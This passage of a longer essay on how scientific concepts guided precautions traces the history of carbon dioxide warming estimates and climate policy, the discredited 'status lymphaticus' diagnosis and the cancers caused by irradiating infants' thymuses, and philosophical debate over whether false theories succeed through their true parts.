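The physicists Anastassia Makarieva and Victor Gorshkov proposed that condensation above a forest lowers the air pressure and draws in moist air from the sea, but this is still disputed. Other researchers want governments to plant trees in dry countries such as Spain to increase rain, although studies there have linked more forest with less water in the rivers. Protecting a large rainforest is much safer than planting a new forest in a dry catchment, because measurements in both kinds of place show that trees affect water differently.

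### Warming as good news

Grove recounts that J. Spotswood Wilson, who believed the earth was drying out, told a scientific meeting in 1858 that felled forests could not explain the change. Wilson attributed it to changing amounts of oxygen and carbonic acid, the old name for carbon dioxide, and expected the earth eventually to become uninhabitable.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first real calculation of carbon dioxide's effect on temperature in 1896. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs much of the heat that the ground gives off as infrared radiation. Arrhenius used measurements of the moon's radiation to estimate how much it absorbs, then worked out by hand how more of the gas would change the temperature at each latitude. He accounted for warmer air holding more water vapour, which also absorbs heat. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the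 earth by 5 to 6°C.

Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, and the prospect of warming did not worry him. He later wrote that burning coal would give future generations milder weather and better harvests. He expected this to take a very long time, because people in the 1890s burned far less coal than they would later.

Other physicists soon objected that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make no difference. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer, but heat escapes to space from high up, where the air is thin and dry. With extra carbon dioxide there, heat escapes from even higher, where the air is colder and gives off less. The earth then warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives. Most scientists did not accept this until better measurements and calculations came out in the 1950s.

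In 1938 Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, revived the theory that adding carbon dioxide to the air warms the earth. He estimated that people had added about 150 billion tonnes of it in fifty years and that three-quarters was still in the air. By his calculation, this should have warmed the earth by 0.003°C a year. Records from about 200 weather stations showed a rise of 0.005°C a year, so by his own figures carbon dioxide could explain a little over half of the warming. Callendar welcomed the warming, which he thought would help farmers at the northern edge of cultivation and hold off the next ice age.

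Both men were right that carbon dioxide would warm the earth, but neither warned about it. They could predict roughly how the temperature would change from their physics, and they judged the consequences as people living in cold countries. The forest theorists had weaker physics, but they predicted less rain, which everyone could see would be bad.

### From a warning to an estimate

President Lyndon Johnson mentioned the build-up of carbon dioxide in a message to Congress in February 1965, and that November his science advisers published a report on pollution with an appendix on the subject. The appendix panel, led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, wrote that "Man is unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment" (quoted in *Climate Science, 50 Years Later*, Physics Today, 2015). The panel expected carbon dioxide to rise by nearly 25% by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate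 markedly, but said nobody could yet predict the effects quantitatively.

The panel wanted the government to look into ways of cooling the earth, such as scattering small reflecting particles over the oceans. It did not suggest burning less coal and oil. The historian Spencer Weart notes that the warning was one item on a long list of environmental concerns, many of which seemed more urgent.

In July 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney led a group of nine scientists who met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on carbon dioxide and climate for the US National Academy of Sciences. Charney had recently worked on a newer theory related to the forest theory. He had argued that overgrazing in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, exposed pale soil, which reflected more sunlight and so weakened the rains. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and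 colleagues estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

The direct effect of the gas was the more certain part of this estimate. Doubling it adds heat at a rate of about 4 watts per square metre (W/m²), a figure that Charney and colleagues thought correct to within 25%. Seen from space, the earth radiates like an object at T = 255 kelvin, or −18°C. A small rise in temperature increases that radiation by 4σT³ for each degree, where σ is a physical constant, which comes to about 3.8 W/m². Balancing the extra heat therefore takes a direct warming of

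ΔT₀ = 4 / 3.8 ≈ 1.1°C

Warming then causes further changes, called feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow exposes darker ground. If each degree of warming leads to a further fraction f of a degree, and that to more in turn, the total is

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

An f of 0.27 gives 1.5°C, 0.63 gives 3°C and 0.76 gives 4.5°C. So most of the uncertainty came from the feedbacks, especially clouds, which could add to the warming or reduce it. Charney and colleagues looked for any effect that could cancel the warming or make it negligible, and found none.

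| Question | Answer in 1979 |
|---|---|
| Was carbon dioxide rising? | Yes, from 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979 |
| How much heat would a doubling add? | About 4 W/m², to within 25% |
| How much would the earth eventually warm? | About 3°C, give or take 1.5°C |
| When would carbon dioxide double? | About 2030 if fuel use grew by 4% a year, or after 2100 if it stayed level |
| How long might the oceans delay the warming? | Perhaps several decades |
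| Which regions would become wetter or drier? | Not yet predictable |
| What would this do to people? | Not yet predictable |

A government most needed the last two answers to decide how much to spend on prevention. That decision was even harder because the warming might be delayed. The oceans absorb heat slowly, so by the time people noticed the warming, they would already be committed to a good deal more. The academy's Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

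### Predictions of cooling

A few scientists in the 1970s expected the climate to cool, and people who doubt climate science often say that scientists back then predicted an ice age. Temperatures in the northern hemisphere had fallen slightly since the 1940s, and some researchers thought that smoke and sulphur from industry, which reflect sunlight, would outweigh the effect of carbon dioxide. *Newsweek* ran a story on "The Cooling World" in 1975. Peter Gwynne, who wrote it, has since asked people to stop using it against climate scientists.

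*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) counted 71 papers published between 1965 and 1979 that bore on whether the earth would cool or warm. Of these, 7 predicted cooling, 44 predicted warming and 20 took no position. The minority who predicted cooling were right that industrial haze cools the earth, but wrong to expect this effect to outweigh and outlast the warming from carbon dioxide. Haze washes out of the air within weeks, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

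Carl Sagan and colleagues made a related mistake in 1979 that could have done real damage. They suggested that clearing the Amazon might be desirable because bare land reflects more sunlight than forest and would offset the greenhouse effect, though they added that it would be prudent to study the matter first. Researchers later found that clearing tropical forest warms the earth, mainly because trees store carbon and cool the air by releasing water. Sagan's group was right about reflection but overlooked the release of water from plants, which Hales had studied two and a half centuries earlier.

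### How the projections turned out

Early projections of warming can now be checked against measurements. In 1972 John Sawyer of the UK Met Office expected a rise of 0.6°C by 2000, and the actual rise was a little over 0.5°C. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures later observed. Ten matched within the margin of error.

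A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than its author assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these causes by comparing how much each model warmed for a given amount of added heat. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. James Hansen's central 1988 projection, for example, gave about 50% too much warming, largely because he overestimated future levels of methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans).

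Farr's law of elevation showed that accurate predictions alone do not prove a theory, but the climate models had stronger support than his law did. Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the laboratory, independently of any weather record, and the models predicted a change that had hardly begun when the first models were published.

### The dispute over the 1983 report

In 1980, when Congress was about to subsidise fuel made from coal and shale, it asked the National Academy of Sciences for a fuller study. The physicist William Nierenberg chaired the committee, which published *Changing Climate* in October 1983. The committee expected carbon dioxide to double around 2070, later than most earlier estimates, and the sea to rise by about 70 cm in a century. Its members wrote that they were deeply concerned and called for much more research, but they did not recommend any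 early move away from fossil fuels.

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of distorting the committee's findings. They argued that scientists were close to agreeing that warming was a serious problem requiring action, but that Nierenberg shaped the summary around the views of the committee's economists, who thought the future too uncertain to justify costly measures and expected people to adapt.

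Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) replied in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* that the summary was the view of the whole committee. Nicolas Nierenberg is the chairman's son (*In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"*, a page on the science education site SERC). The three found no sign in the minutes that the scientists had objected. Jesse Ausubel, another member of the project, had written most of the summary, and all but two of the outside reviewers thought its tone about right.

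They also argued that nobody important was recommending more. A group of physicists advising the government had written in 1979 that the uncertainties were too great for far-reaching action. The Environmental Protection Agency published a more alarming forecast in the same week as *Changing Climate*. The agency calculated that banning coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce the warming expected by 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C, but judged a ban politically and economically impossible.

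The reply has the better evidence on whether Nierenberg misrepresented his colleagues, because it draws on the committee's own records and a senior academy official's recollections. However, Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that the reviewers saw, and scientists who sign a summary may still wish it were stronger. The Reagan administration soon used *Changing Climate* to dismiss the agency's forecast as exaggerated.

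Several of the committee's members had written in 1980, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." They were too optimistic about how quickly scientists would pin down the most important number, the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews the science, still put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range as Charney. The IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021, when carbon dioxide had risen from 334 parts per million to about 415.

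### "Dangerous" interference

Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, and more than 150 of them signed it at the summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. The convention aimed to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would cause "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It did not specify that level, stating only that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should be safe and economies should be able to keep developing.

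More research in physics could not have supplied the missing number. Scientists can estimate how far the sea will rise for a given amount of carbon dioxide, but a rise that barely affects Switzerland could make the Maldives uninhabitable. Calling a change "dangerous" means judging whose losses matter and how much risk is acceptable. The word's vagueness probably helped so many governments to sign, since none had to accept another's judgement, but it also left them with no way to work out how much each should cut emissions.

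Under the convention, rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments finally set a numerical limit on warming, promising to hold it well below 2°C and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. By 2024, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990.

### Why the weaker idea moved governments sooner

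Poivre gave his warning in 1763 and signed the rules for Mauritius six years later. After the report to Johnson, 27 years passed before countries adopted a climate convention, and it set no binding cuts. The quality of the two concepts can't explain the difference, because the carbon dioxide theory had measurements, a tested mechanism and a numerical estimate, while the forest theory had none of these when officials first acted on it.

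The costs explain much more. The Crown had not yet sold the land on Tobago, so it could reserve a fifth of the island without taking anything from a planter. It ignored the people who did lose by it. The planters expected to get the benefit themselves, in rain and timber. Under the earlier rule for precautions, a measure that seems so cheap is worth taking even on quite weak evidence. Cutting carbon dioxide, by contrast, meant replacing the main source of energy in every industrial country, and a country that acted alone would pay the whole cost while preventing only a small part of the warming.

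CFCs are a useful comparison because the science behind their danger was also good. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit CFCs. Only a few companies made them, and substitutes were being developed. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the agreement prevented a good deal of warming. Nierenberg's committee had suggested in 1983 that greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide might be an easier place to start.

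## The enlarged thymus, a concept that led precaution astray

From the 1890s to the 1950s, doctors wrongly believed that an enlarged thymus could kill a healthy child. Their theory had much the same support as the correct theory that carbon dioxide warms the earth, which was backed by measurements, a mechanism and eventually the agreement of most experts. Doctors gave thousands of infants X-rays to shrink the gland, and some of those infants later developed cancer.

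The thymus lies in front of the windpipe, in the upper chest. It is large in small children and shrinks with age. It helps the immune system develop, but nobody knew this until the second half of the twentieth century.

### A disease to explain sudden death

Doctors had long suspected that a large thymus could suffocate a child by pressing on the windpipe. Dally (1997), in *Status Lymphaticus*, recounts that the German physician Friedleben studied this possibility carefully and announced in 1858 that "there is no thymic asthma". Most doctors continued to believe that the condition existed.

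Strangulation could not easily explain why some children died without any trouble breathing. Doctors saw more such deaths after 1847, when they began to use chloroform in operations. By the most common estimate, chloroform killed one in 2,000 to 3,000 patients, often healthy young people having minor surgery. From 1874, doctors in England also had to give a cause for every death, and "visitation of God" was no longer acceptable.

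In 1889 Arnold Paltauf, a professor in Vienna, found a large thymus and excess lymphatic tissue throughout the body in people who had died suddenly. He doubted that the thymus killed by pressure. He proposed that the excess tissue was a sign of a weak constitution, and that a trivial shock could kill people who had it. Doctors called the condition status lymphaticus. British doctors thought a typical victim was a child who dropped dead after seeing a friend nearly run over.

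The diagnosis spared doctors a good deal of blame. In *The Status Lymphaticus and the Ductless Glands*, Park (1905) told American surgeons that the diagnosis explained many deaths usually blamed on the anaesthetic or the anaesthetist. In 1909 the *Lancet* remarked that one such death might have supported a charge of manslaughter if nobody had examined the body.

Researchers also proposed new mechanisms. *Medicine*, a 1903 summary of work by the pathologist George Blumer, reports that he thought the lymphatic tissue poisoned the body intermittently, because the tissue resembled that of guinea pigs another researcher had poisoned. William Osler, one of the most influential physicians of the time, described the condition in his textbook. By the early 1920s, more than 820 papers had discussed it.

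England and Wales recognised status lymphaticus as an official cause of death in 1911. Greenwood and Woods (1927), in *Status Thymico-Lymphaticus Considered in the Light of Recent Work on the Thymus*, counted between 145 and 273 deaths attributed to it or associated with it each year up to 1924. The 1911 deaths included 25 under anaesthesia. Of the 20 for which the anaesthetic was recorded, 19 involved chloroform or a mixture containing it. The official report concluded that status lymphaticus seldom killed people who were given ether. A simpler explanation was that chloroform caused the deaths, although confirming this would require knowing how many patients had received each drug.

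### Why healthy children seemed to have large glands

A doctor has to know how large a normal thymus is before calling one enlarged. Paltauf gave no measurements. McGuire (1904), in *Status Lymphaticus; Its Relation to Sudden Death*, wrote that the gland normally begins to shrink shortly after birth, while *The Status Lymphaticus* (1907), a medical article, stated that it grows until the end of the second year. Both accepted that the disease existed.

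Most pathologists judged the size of the thymus by eye, comparing it with those they usually saw. They mainly examined children who had died after a long illness, which shrinks the thymus, so a shrunken gland came to look normal. When a healthy child died suddenly, they mistook a thymus of ordinary size for an enlarged one.

Two cases in Croskery's *Sudden or Unexpected Death*, an Edinburgh thesis from the 1920s, illustrate the difference. A three-year-old girl with a tuberculous mass blocking her intestine had a thymus weighing just under 10 g. A well-nourished five-year-old boy, who died minutes after waking from a tonsil operation, had a thymus weighing 26 g. Someone used to seeing glands like the girl's would have thought the boy's enormous.

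Pathologists were therefore right that children who died suddenly had larger thymuses than most other dead children, and they could confirm this repeatedly. Their mistake was to treat the thymuses of the sick children as normal, and more post-mortems of the same kind could not correct it.

Some doctors understood this. In the 1860s Samuel Wilks, a London physician, taught that plenty of lymphatic tissue was a sign of health in a child. In 1936 another leading physician, Humphry Rolleston, wrote of the thymus that "its real size is seen only in cases of sudden death in health". Yet in the same book he recommended early use of X-rays to prevent deaths from an enlarged thymus.

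X-ray images seemed to let doctors measure the gland in living children, but doctors again used the wrong standard for comparison. They had based their idea of a normal chest on adults who stood upright and held their breath. A baby won't do either, and the shadow in the middle of its chest changes with every breath and heartbeat. According to an American textbook from 1940, 25 to 50% of healthy infants and children had shadows that doctors would call abnormally wide.

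### Shrinking the gland

Surgeons were the first to try to prevent these deaths. Since the thymus had no known function, they removed it or stitched it to the breastbone to keep it from pressing on the windpipe. In one series of operations, a third of the patients died, though most had seemed healthy beforehand.

X-rays looked much safer. In 1903 a German researcher found that they shrank lymphatic tissue in animals more readily than other tissue. In 1907 the American doctor Alfred Friedlander used X-rays on a child diagnosed with status lymphaticus, and the child's thymus shrank. Soon almost every textbook recommended the treatment. Many doctors gave it to children before surgery, some paediatricians gave it routinely to normal infants, and a few people suggested giving it to every newborn.

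The treatment appeared to work because the gland did shrink and the children nearly always lived. But they would nearly always have lived anyway. Greenwood and Woods give 289 deaths of children under five in 1923 and 1924 together, when about 750,000 babies were born in England and Wales each year. That is about one death for every 5,000 births. Suppose a doctor irradiated 100 infants whose risk was ten times the average. Even if the X-rays did nothing, the expected number of deaths would be only

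100 × 10/5,000 = 0.2

so the doctor would probably never lose a patient. Noisy breathing and breath-holding attacks, which were common reasons for treatment, also tend to pass as a child grows. Like the parents who gave a child with diarrhoea less to drink and saw less stool, doctors were watching an outcome that did not tell them whether the child was safer.

### The British inquiry

By the 1920s several pathologists doubted that the disease existed. J. A. Hammar, a Swede who spent many years studying the normal thymus, denied that the gland killed anyone. In 1926 Britain's Medical Research Council and the Pathological Society formed a committee to investigate. Its contributors were to examine sudden deaths of apparently healthy people and measure the thymuses of people killed in accidents to learn how large the gland normally was.

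Croskery, one of the contributors, examined 47 sudden deaths, of which 21 were accidents. Post-mortems found a sufficient cause in 19 of the other 26. One of these was a ten-year-old girl who had diphtheria and the kind of noisy, obstructed breathing that doctors had long blamed on the thymus.

Greenwood and Woods compared the evidence for the diagnosis to testimony in witchcraft trials and, as Dally quotes them, thought that "cause unknown" would be a better entry on a death certificate. In its final report in 1931, based on 680 post-mortems, the committee found that a normal thymus could weigh as much as 70 or 80 g in people up to the age of 16, and that no group of patients had glands of a significantly different size. It concluded that status lymphaticus did not exist.

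### Why doctors kept treating it

Many clinicians objected that the committee had studied only the dead. In 1937 Alan Moncrieff, of the children's hospital at Great Ormond Street in London, described twelve young children to the Royal Society of Medicine. They had fainting, fits or difficulty breathing, and their X-rays seemed to show a large thymus. He reported that such symptoms disappeared after irradiation. He was right that post-mortems could not show how treatment affected living children, but his twelve cases could not show this either, because he had no comparison group. Moncrieff said he did not have the courage to withhold X-rays while he tried something else, which was humane if the danger was real but prevented him from finding out whether it was.

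Doctors faced legal pressure as well. The pathologist William Boyd wrote in 1932 that if a child with a wide chest shadow died under anaesthetic, a surgeon who had not ordered irradiation first might be liable for malpractice. A surgeon who did order it took no visible risk, because any cancer caused by the radiation would appear years later, probably in another doctor's practice.

Dally thinks the diagnosis lasted because it met a need, and that the need faded as safer anaesthetics replaced chloroform and doctors began to describe cot death as a separate problem. The timing fits, though the cancer reports of the 1950s probably did more to end the treatment. Even so, Wilfrid Sheldon, a leading English paediatrician, continued to advise irradiation in his textbook until 1962.

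### The children of Rochester

Doctors knew by 1910 that X-rays could cause cancer, but for decades they seem not to have applied this knowledge when treating infants. In 1949 two American doctors described a five-year-old with several skin cancers whose thymus had been treated with X-rays soon after birth. A 1950 study found that 10 of 28 young people with thyroid cancer had received the same treatment in infancy. *Thyroid Carcinoma in Children and Adolescents*, a review, attributes a peak in childhood thyroid cancer around 1950 to X-ray treatment for common conditions, including acne, ringworm of the scalp and a large thymus. Doctors usually diagnosed these cancers 10 to 20 years after exposure.

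The best evidence comes from Rochester, New York, where Louis Hempelmann began a long study in 1951. According to *Risk of coronary events 55 Years after Thymic irradiation* (Adams, Fisher and colleagues, 2018), he collected the records of nearly every hospital and clinic in the area that had irradiated children for an enlarged thymus. The study followed 2,657 people treated between 1926 and 1957 and 4,833 of their untreated siblings. Almost all the treated children were no more than a year old at the time, and 89% had only one or two sessions.

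*Thyroid Cancer Risk 40 Years after Irradiation for an Enlarged Thymus* (Adams, Shore and colleagues, 2010) found 50 cases of thyroid cancer in the irradiated group and 13 among the siblings, though there were far more siblings. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the rate was 5.6 times as high in the irradiated group (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.8). The risk seemed to fall after 40 years but was still raised when the typical participant was in their late fifties. *Breast cancer risk 55+ years after irradiation for an enlarged thymus* (Adams, Dozier and colleagues) found that irradiated women also had more breast cancer. Adams and colleagues found almost the same rate of heart attacks in both groups, so the treatment does not seem to have damaged the heart.

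Siblings make a good comparison because they share parents and usually a home. The study still has weaknesses. Doctors may have looked harder for thyroid cancer in people they knew had been irradiated, and 56% of the irradiated group replied to the last survey, compared with only 41% of the siblings. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, especially since people who had received larger doses had more thyroid cancer.

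At the siblings' rate, the irradiated group would have had about 9 thyroid cancers (50/5.6). The X-rays therefore caused about 41, or one for every 65 children treated. Even if status lymphaticus had been real and X-rays had prevented every death from it, irradiating all newborns at these doses would have caused about 75 thyroid cancers for each death prevented. Most people survive thyroid cancer, but the harm would still have far outweighed the benefit. In fact the treatment prevented none of these deaths, so e in the earlier rule for precautions was zero, and no estimate of the danger could have justified the treatment.

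### A check that needed only a pair of scales

Doctors could have exposed the error in 1889 by weighing the thymuses of healthy children who had died in accidents, since coroners already investigated such deaths. If these thymuses were as large as those of children who had died mysteriously, a large thymus could not explain the mysterious deaths. The British committee made this comparison almost forty years later.

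Dally repeats a story that shows the harm the missing comparison could do, though she had lost the reference. A child of five was found twitching and dying on a staircase. The child's thymus was "large", and the death was recorded as status lymphaticus. The next day a plumber was found dying in the same place, and part of the staircase turned out to be touching a live electric cable. If the story is true, the child had a normal thymus and was electrocuted, and the diagnosis stopped people from looking for the real cause.

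The theory's scientific support was much weaker than it looked, because all of it depended on the same faulty comparison. Osler and the other experts had learned what a thymus should look like from the same kinds of bodies, so their agreement added little. They proposed mechanisms by which a large thymus might kill, but nobody had shown that the victims' glands were unusually large. Doctors could see that X-rays shrank the gland, but this only showed that X-rays shrink lymphatic tissue.

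Researchers still argue about the thymus in sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. A 1976 study found smaller thymuses in such babies than in its control group, but the recent review *Reconsidering the Complex Role of Inflammation in Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* reports that the thymus is generally heavier in SIDS. One of the studies it relies on, *Age-related cytokine imbalance in the thymus in sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (Qu, Preuss and colleagues, 2023), compared 26 babies who died of SIDS with 16 who died of other causes. Some of those 16 had severe infections, which could have shrunk their thymuses. *A perspective on SIDS pathogenesis* attributes conflicting results on organ weights partly to such differences between control groups.

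## What separated the reliable concepts from the misleading ones

Of the seven cases so far, only the enlarged thymus never led anyone to a useful precaution. In most of the others, the same concept led people to some actions that protected them and others that failed or did harm.

| Case | Concept | An action that helped | An action that failed or did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| London's sewers | Foul air causes cholera | Carrying sewage out of the city | Flushing sewage into the Thames |
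| Air after germ theory | Diseases spread by contact and large drops | Keeping people apart | Plastic screens |
| Quarantine | Disease travels with people and goods | Isolating travellers and goods against plague | Cordons against cholera |
| Scurvy | Acid prevents scurvy | Fresh lemon juice | Preserved lime juice |
| Customs | Various | Running uphill after an earthquake | Giving children with diarrhoea less to drink |
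| Climate | Forests bring rain | Protecting trees on steep slopes | Planting trees in dry valleys |
| The thymus | A large thymus can kill a child | None | X-rays |

The table omits the carbon dioxide theory because governments did so little about it for so long. The row on customs combines separate beliefs, but in each of the other five rows with a success, a single concept led to both a good action and a bad one, so whether the concept was true can't explain the difference. Six other explanations are plausible.

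### Signs and causes

One explanation is that a sign is reliable when it shares a cause with the danger. Simeulue supports this best, because the same movement of the seabed causes both the shaking and the wave. London fits worst. Sewage produced the smell and spread cholera, so the smell was a fair warning in 1848 too, but the officials who acted on it polluted the water further. People can therefore recognize a danger from a sign that shares its cause and still choose the wrong precaution.

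People at the time could partly check whether a sign was reliable by looking for places that had the sign without the danger. London had an appalling smell but little disease in the summer of 1858. Finding out why a sign worked was much harder. Orlove and Cane needed satellite records to explain the Pleiades forecasts.

Another explanation is that the good precautions removed the cause of the danger, while the bad ones removed only its sign. This fits the thymus case best, because X-rays shrank the gland but did nothing about whatever was killing the children. It doesn't fit Simeulue, where running uphill saved people without stopping the wave, or quarantine, which protected people from plague without curing anyone. The explanation fits these cases better if a good precaution only has to keep the danger from reaching people, but then it is nearly circular, because that is what it means for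 a precaution to work.

Even without a theory of disease, Chadwick's commission could have asked, before flushing the drains, where the sewage would go next and who would come into contact with it there. Chadwick knew it would go into the river, but he was thinking about the air, not about who drank the water.

### Feedback and agreement

Quick and visible feedback helps explain the success of fresh lemon juice. One of Lind's patients was fit for duty after six days of fruit, whereas about 15 years passed before the Arctic expedition showed that the lime juice gave poor protection against scurvy.

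Thymus irradiation is the case that least fits the idea that quick, visible feedback made concepts reliable. Doctors who irradiated the thymus had such feedback, since the gland shrank and the child lived. The islanders of Simeulue waited 97 years to find out whether their story worked, and it did. Feedback is useful only if it concerns the outcome people care about and that outcome would have been different without the precaution. Doctors could have checked both points, and they could have learned from the registers of deaths that almost every untreated child would live too.

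The theory that carbon dioxide warms the earth gained the most from independent evidence, because the laboratory measurements and the temperature records were unlikely to share a mistake. Simeulue is again an exception, since its people took a sound precaution based on one story about one event.

Evidence can also look more independent than it is. In the 1850s, Smith's air samples, Farr's figures on crowding and his law of elevation all supported the foul-air theory. But filth, foul air, foul water and poverty were all worst in much the same districts, so each of these results mainly confirmed that those districts were deadly. The way to check was to ask whether a result would have been different if the theory were false. Some of Snow's evidence passed this check. Tulodziecki mentions a brewery in the middle of the Soho outbreak where the men breathed the same air as their neighbours but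 there were hardly any cases. The brewery had its own well, and its owner believed that the men, who received an allowance of malt liquor, drank no water at all.

### Cheap errors and changed conditions

Some misleading concepts did little damage because following them required little sacrifice. The clearest example is the Fijian taboos, since women who avoided octopus and freshwater eel for no good reason lost only a few meals. Lime juice was cheap, and the navy could have gone back to lemons at any time, but the juice still failed to prevent scurvy. Quarantine against plague was expensive and often cruel, but it probably saved many lives. Acting on a doubtful concept is more reasonable when it requires little sacrifice, but that doesn't make the concept more likely to be right.

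People usually know how much money and time a precaution takes, but delayed harm is easier to overlook. Irradiating a baby seemed to have almost no downside, although doctors already knew enough about X-rays to consider the risk of cancer.

The last explanation is that concepts work under the conditions in which people formed them. The strongest support comes from scurvy, where the navy applied a lesson learned from lemons to bottled lime juice. Governments did much the same when they used quarantine against cholera. Chapin made the reverse mistake when he treated the errors about malaria and yellow fever as evidence against airborne infection in general.

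The thymus theory fits this explanation worst, because it was wrong from the start and doctors went on using it in the same conditions that had produced it, post-mortems after sudden deaths. Still, a change of conditions was the easiest of the six things to check. The Admiralty knew it had changed the fruit and could have tested whether the change mattered.

None of the six explanations sorts all the cases correctly. The most useful ones for deciding what to do are those that lead to a question people can answer before acting. Asking where the sewage would go would have counted against the flushing, asking what would happen to untreated children would have cast doubt on the X-rays, and asking what had changed since the lemons would have cast doubt on the limes.

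### Precision as a rival explanation

The cases give little support to the idea that precise concepts are more reliable than vague ones. Farr's law of elevation was an exact formula, and Tulodziecki points out that it was much more specific than anything his rivals, including Snow, could offer, but his theory was wrong. Health agencies repeated the figure of 5 µm for decades, though it was too small by a factor of about 20. The rough rule "run uphill after about a minute of strong shaking" saved a village, and the belief that fresh food prevents scurvy, though vaguer than it sounds, was a better guide than acidity.

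Some evidence suggests that precision made concepts more reliable. The thymus theory might not have survived if Paltauf had weighed a few dozen normal glands. Chick's measurements also made it possible to rely on bottled lemon juice, but she was measuring the relevant property, how well a food protected an animal from scurvy. A naval chemist could have measured the acidity of lime juice to three decimal places without learning whether it prevented the disease.

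A precise claim is easier to refute, but this helps only if people are willing to give up the theory when the evidence goes against it. The City's medical officer kept Farr's law even after the epidemic of 1866 had contradicted it.

### Do false theories succeed through their true parts?

Philosophers have long disputed how a false theory can make correct predictions. Scientific realists think a theory that makes accurate and surprising predictions is probably at least roughly true, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Their opponents reply that many successful theories turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes an early version of this reply from Leo Tolstoy, who wrote in 1893 that some of what his contemporaries called science would one day look like medieval scholasticism.

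Selective realists accept that whole theories are often false, but argue that they succeed because parts of them are true. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought the parts that survive are equations. For example, Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although Maxwell had a very different idea of what light is. However, not all equations survive, and Farr's law is one that did not.

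Tulodziecki uses the miasma theory as a counterexample to selective realism. She considers only predictions of facts that nobody had used to build the theory, such as Smith's finding that the air was dirtiest where most people died. She traces these predictions to three claims: that rotting material gives off organic matter that causes disease, that this matter hangs in the air, and that it reaches people that way. The theory needs the first claim to predict which places will have bad air, and the other two to predict anything about air. She also thinks the claims were already as weak as they could be, because miasmatists knew so little about what the harmful matter was. She argues that germ theory nevertheless kept none of them.

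The claim that disease doesn't travel through the air is right about cholera but goes too far if it means disease in general, since measles and tuberculosis do travel through the air, though not from rotting matter. According to *Abandoning the Realism Debate*, doctors didn't drop miasma theory all at once. They absorbed pieces of it into germ theory and gradually replaced them until none of the original elements was left.

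Alai (2021) gives the best realist reply in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, arguing that a false claim can yield a risky prediction only if it contains a weaker, true claim that yields the prediction by itself. Suppose Newton had said that a demigod inside each body pulls on the demigods in all the others, with a force that follows his law of gravitation. His predictions would have been just as good, because they would have come from the law alone. Similarly, Dmitri Mendeleev predicted new chemical elements from the belief that an element's atomic weight determines its chemical properties, when in fact its atomic number does. But his belief implied that some quantity roughly proportional to atomic weight determines the properties, and this weaker claim is true and was enough for his predictions.

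The same treatment works on miasma. The theory implied that disease is most common where filth collects, and that filth fouls the air. Those two claims alone predict that Smith would find the dirtiest air in Manchester's deadliest districts. If filth also collects on low ground, the broad pattern behind Farr's law follows too. Neither prediction requires the air to carry the disease, so Tulodziecki seems to be wrong that her three claims can't be weakened.

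The claim that remains, though, is about where people fall ill and hardly at all about why. Even "filth causes cholera" would be too strong, as the history of the Broad Street well had shown. Alai considers the objection that realists could keep weakening a theory until only a description of the observations is left. He replies that later theories also add new content, some of which lasts. That is a good answer for astronomy, where Kepler, Newton and Einstein all held that the sun has some effect on the planets that weakens with distance, but it is much less convincing for miasma.

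The predictions weren't especially risky either, and realists rely on risky ones. Alai's example is the magnetism of the electron, which physicists predicted so accurately that one philosopher put the odds of a chance match at 5 in 100 million. In contrast, anyone who had walked through Manchester might have guessed that the air was worse in the slums. Farr's formula was a riskier prediction, but he had fitted its constant to the deaths of 1849, and it failed in 1866.

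The philosopher David Harker suggests trusting the parts of a theory that let it predict what its rivals can't. Hricko, in *Comparative success and empirical progress without approximate truth*, replies with four historical cases in which theories beat their rivals because of parts that were not even approximately true. Explanatory success was also an unreliable guide in the London cholera debate of the 1850s. Snow's theory that water spread the disease could explain the deaths among miners, while the miasmatists could explain how cholera appeared in places where no patient seemed to have brought it. Even Parkes, who doubted Snow's evidence, wrote that proof of the water theory would be "an immense gain to science".

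Alai also accepts that nobody can be certain, at the time or later, which parts of a theory are responsible for its success. Officials can't wait for hindsight, but they can act without identifying the true part by asking whether an action would still make sense if only a weaker version of the theory were true. In 1848 the weaker version was that something in filth made people ill by some route. On that view, it was sensible to carry sewage away from people and reckless to put it in their drinking water. The flushing made sense only if the route was the air, which was the part of the theory with the least evidence.

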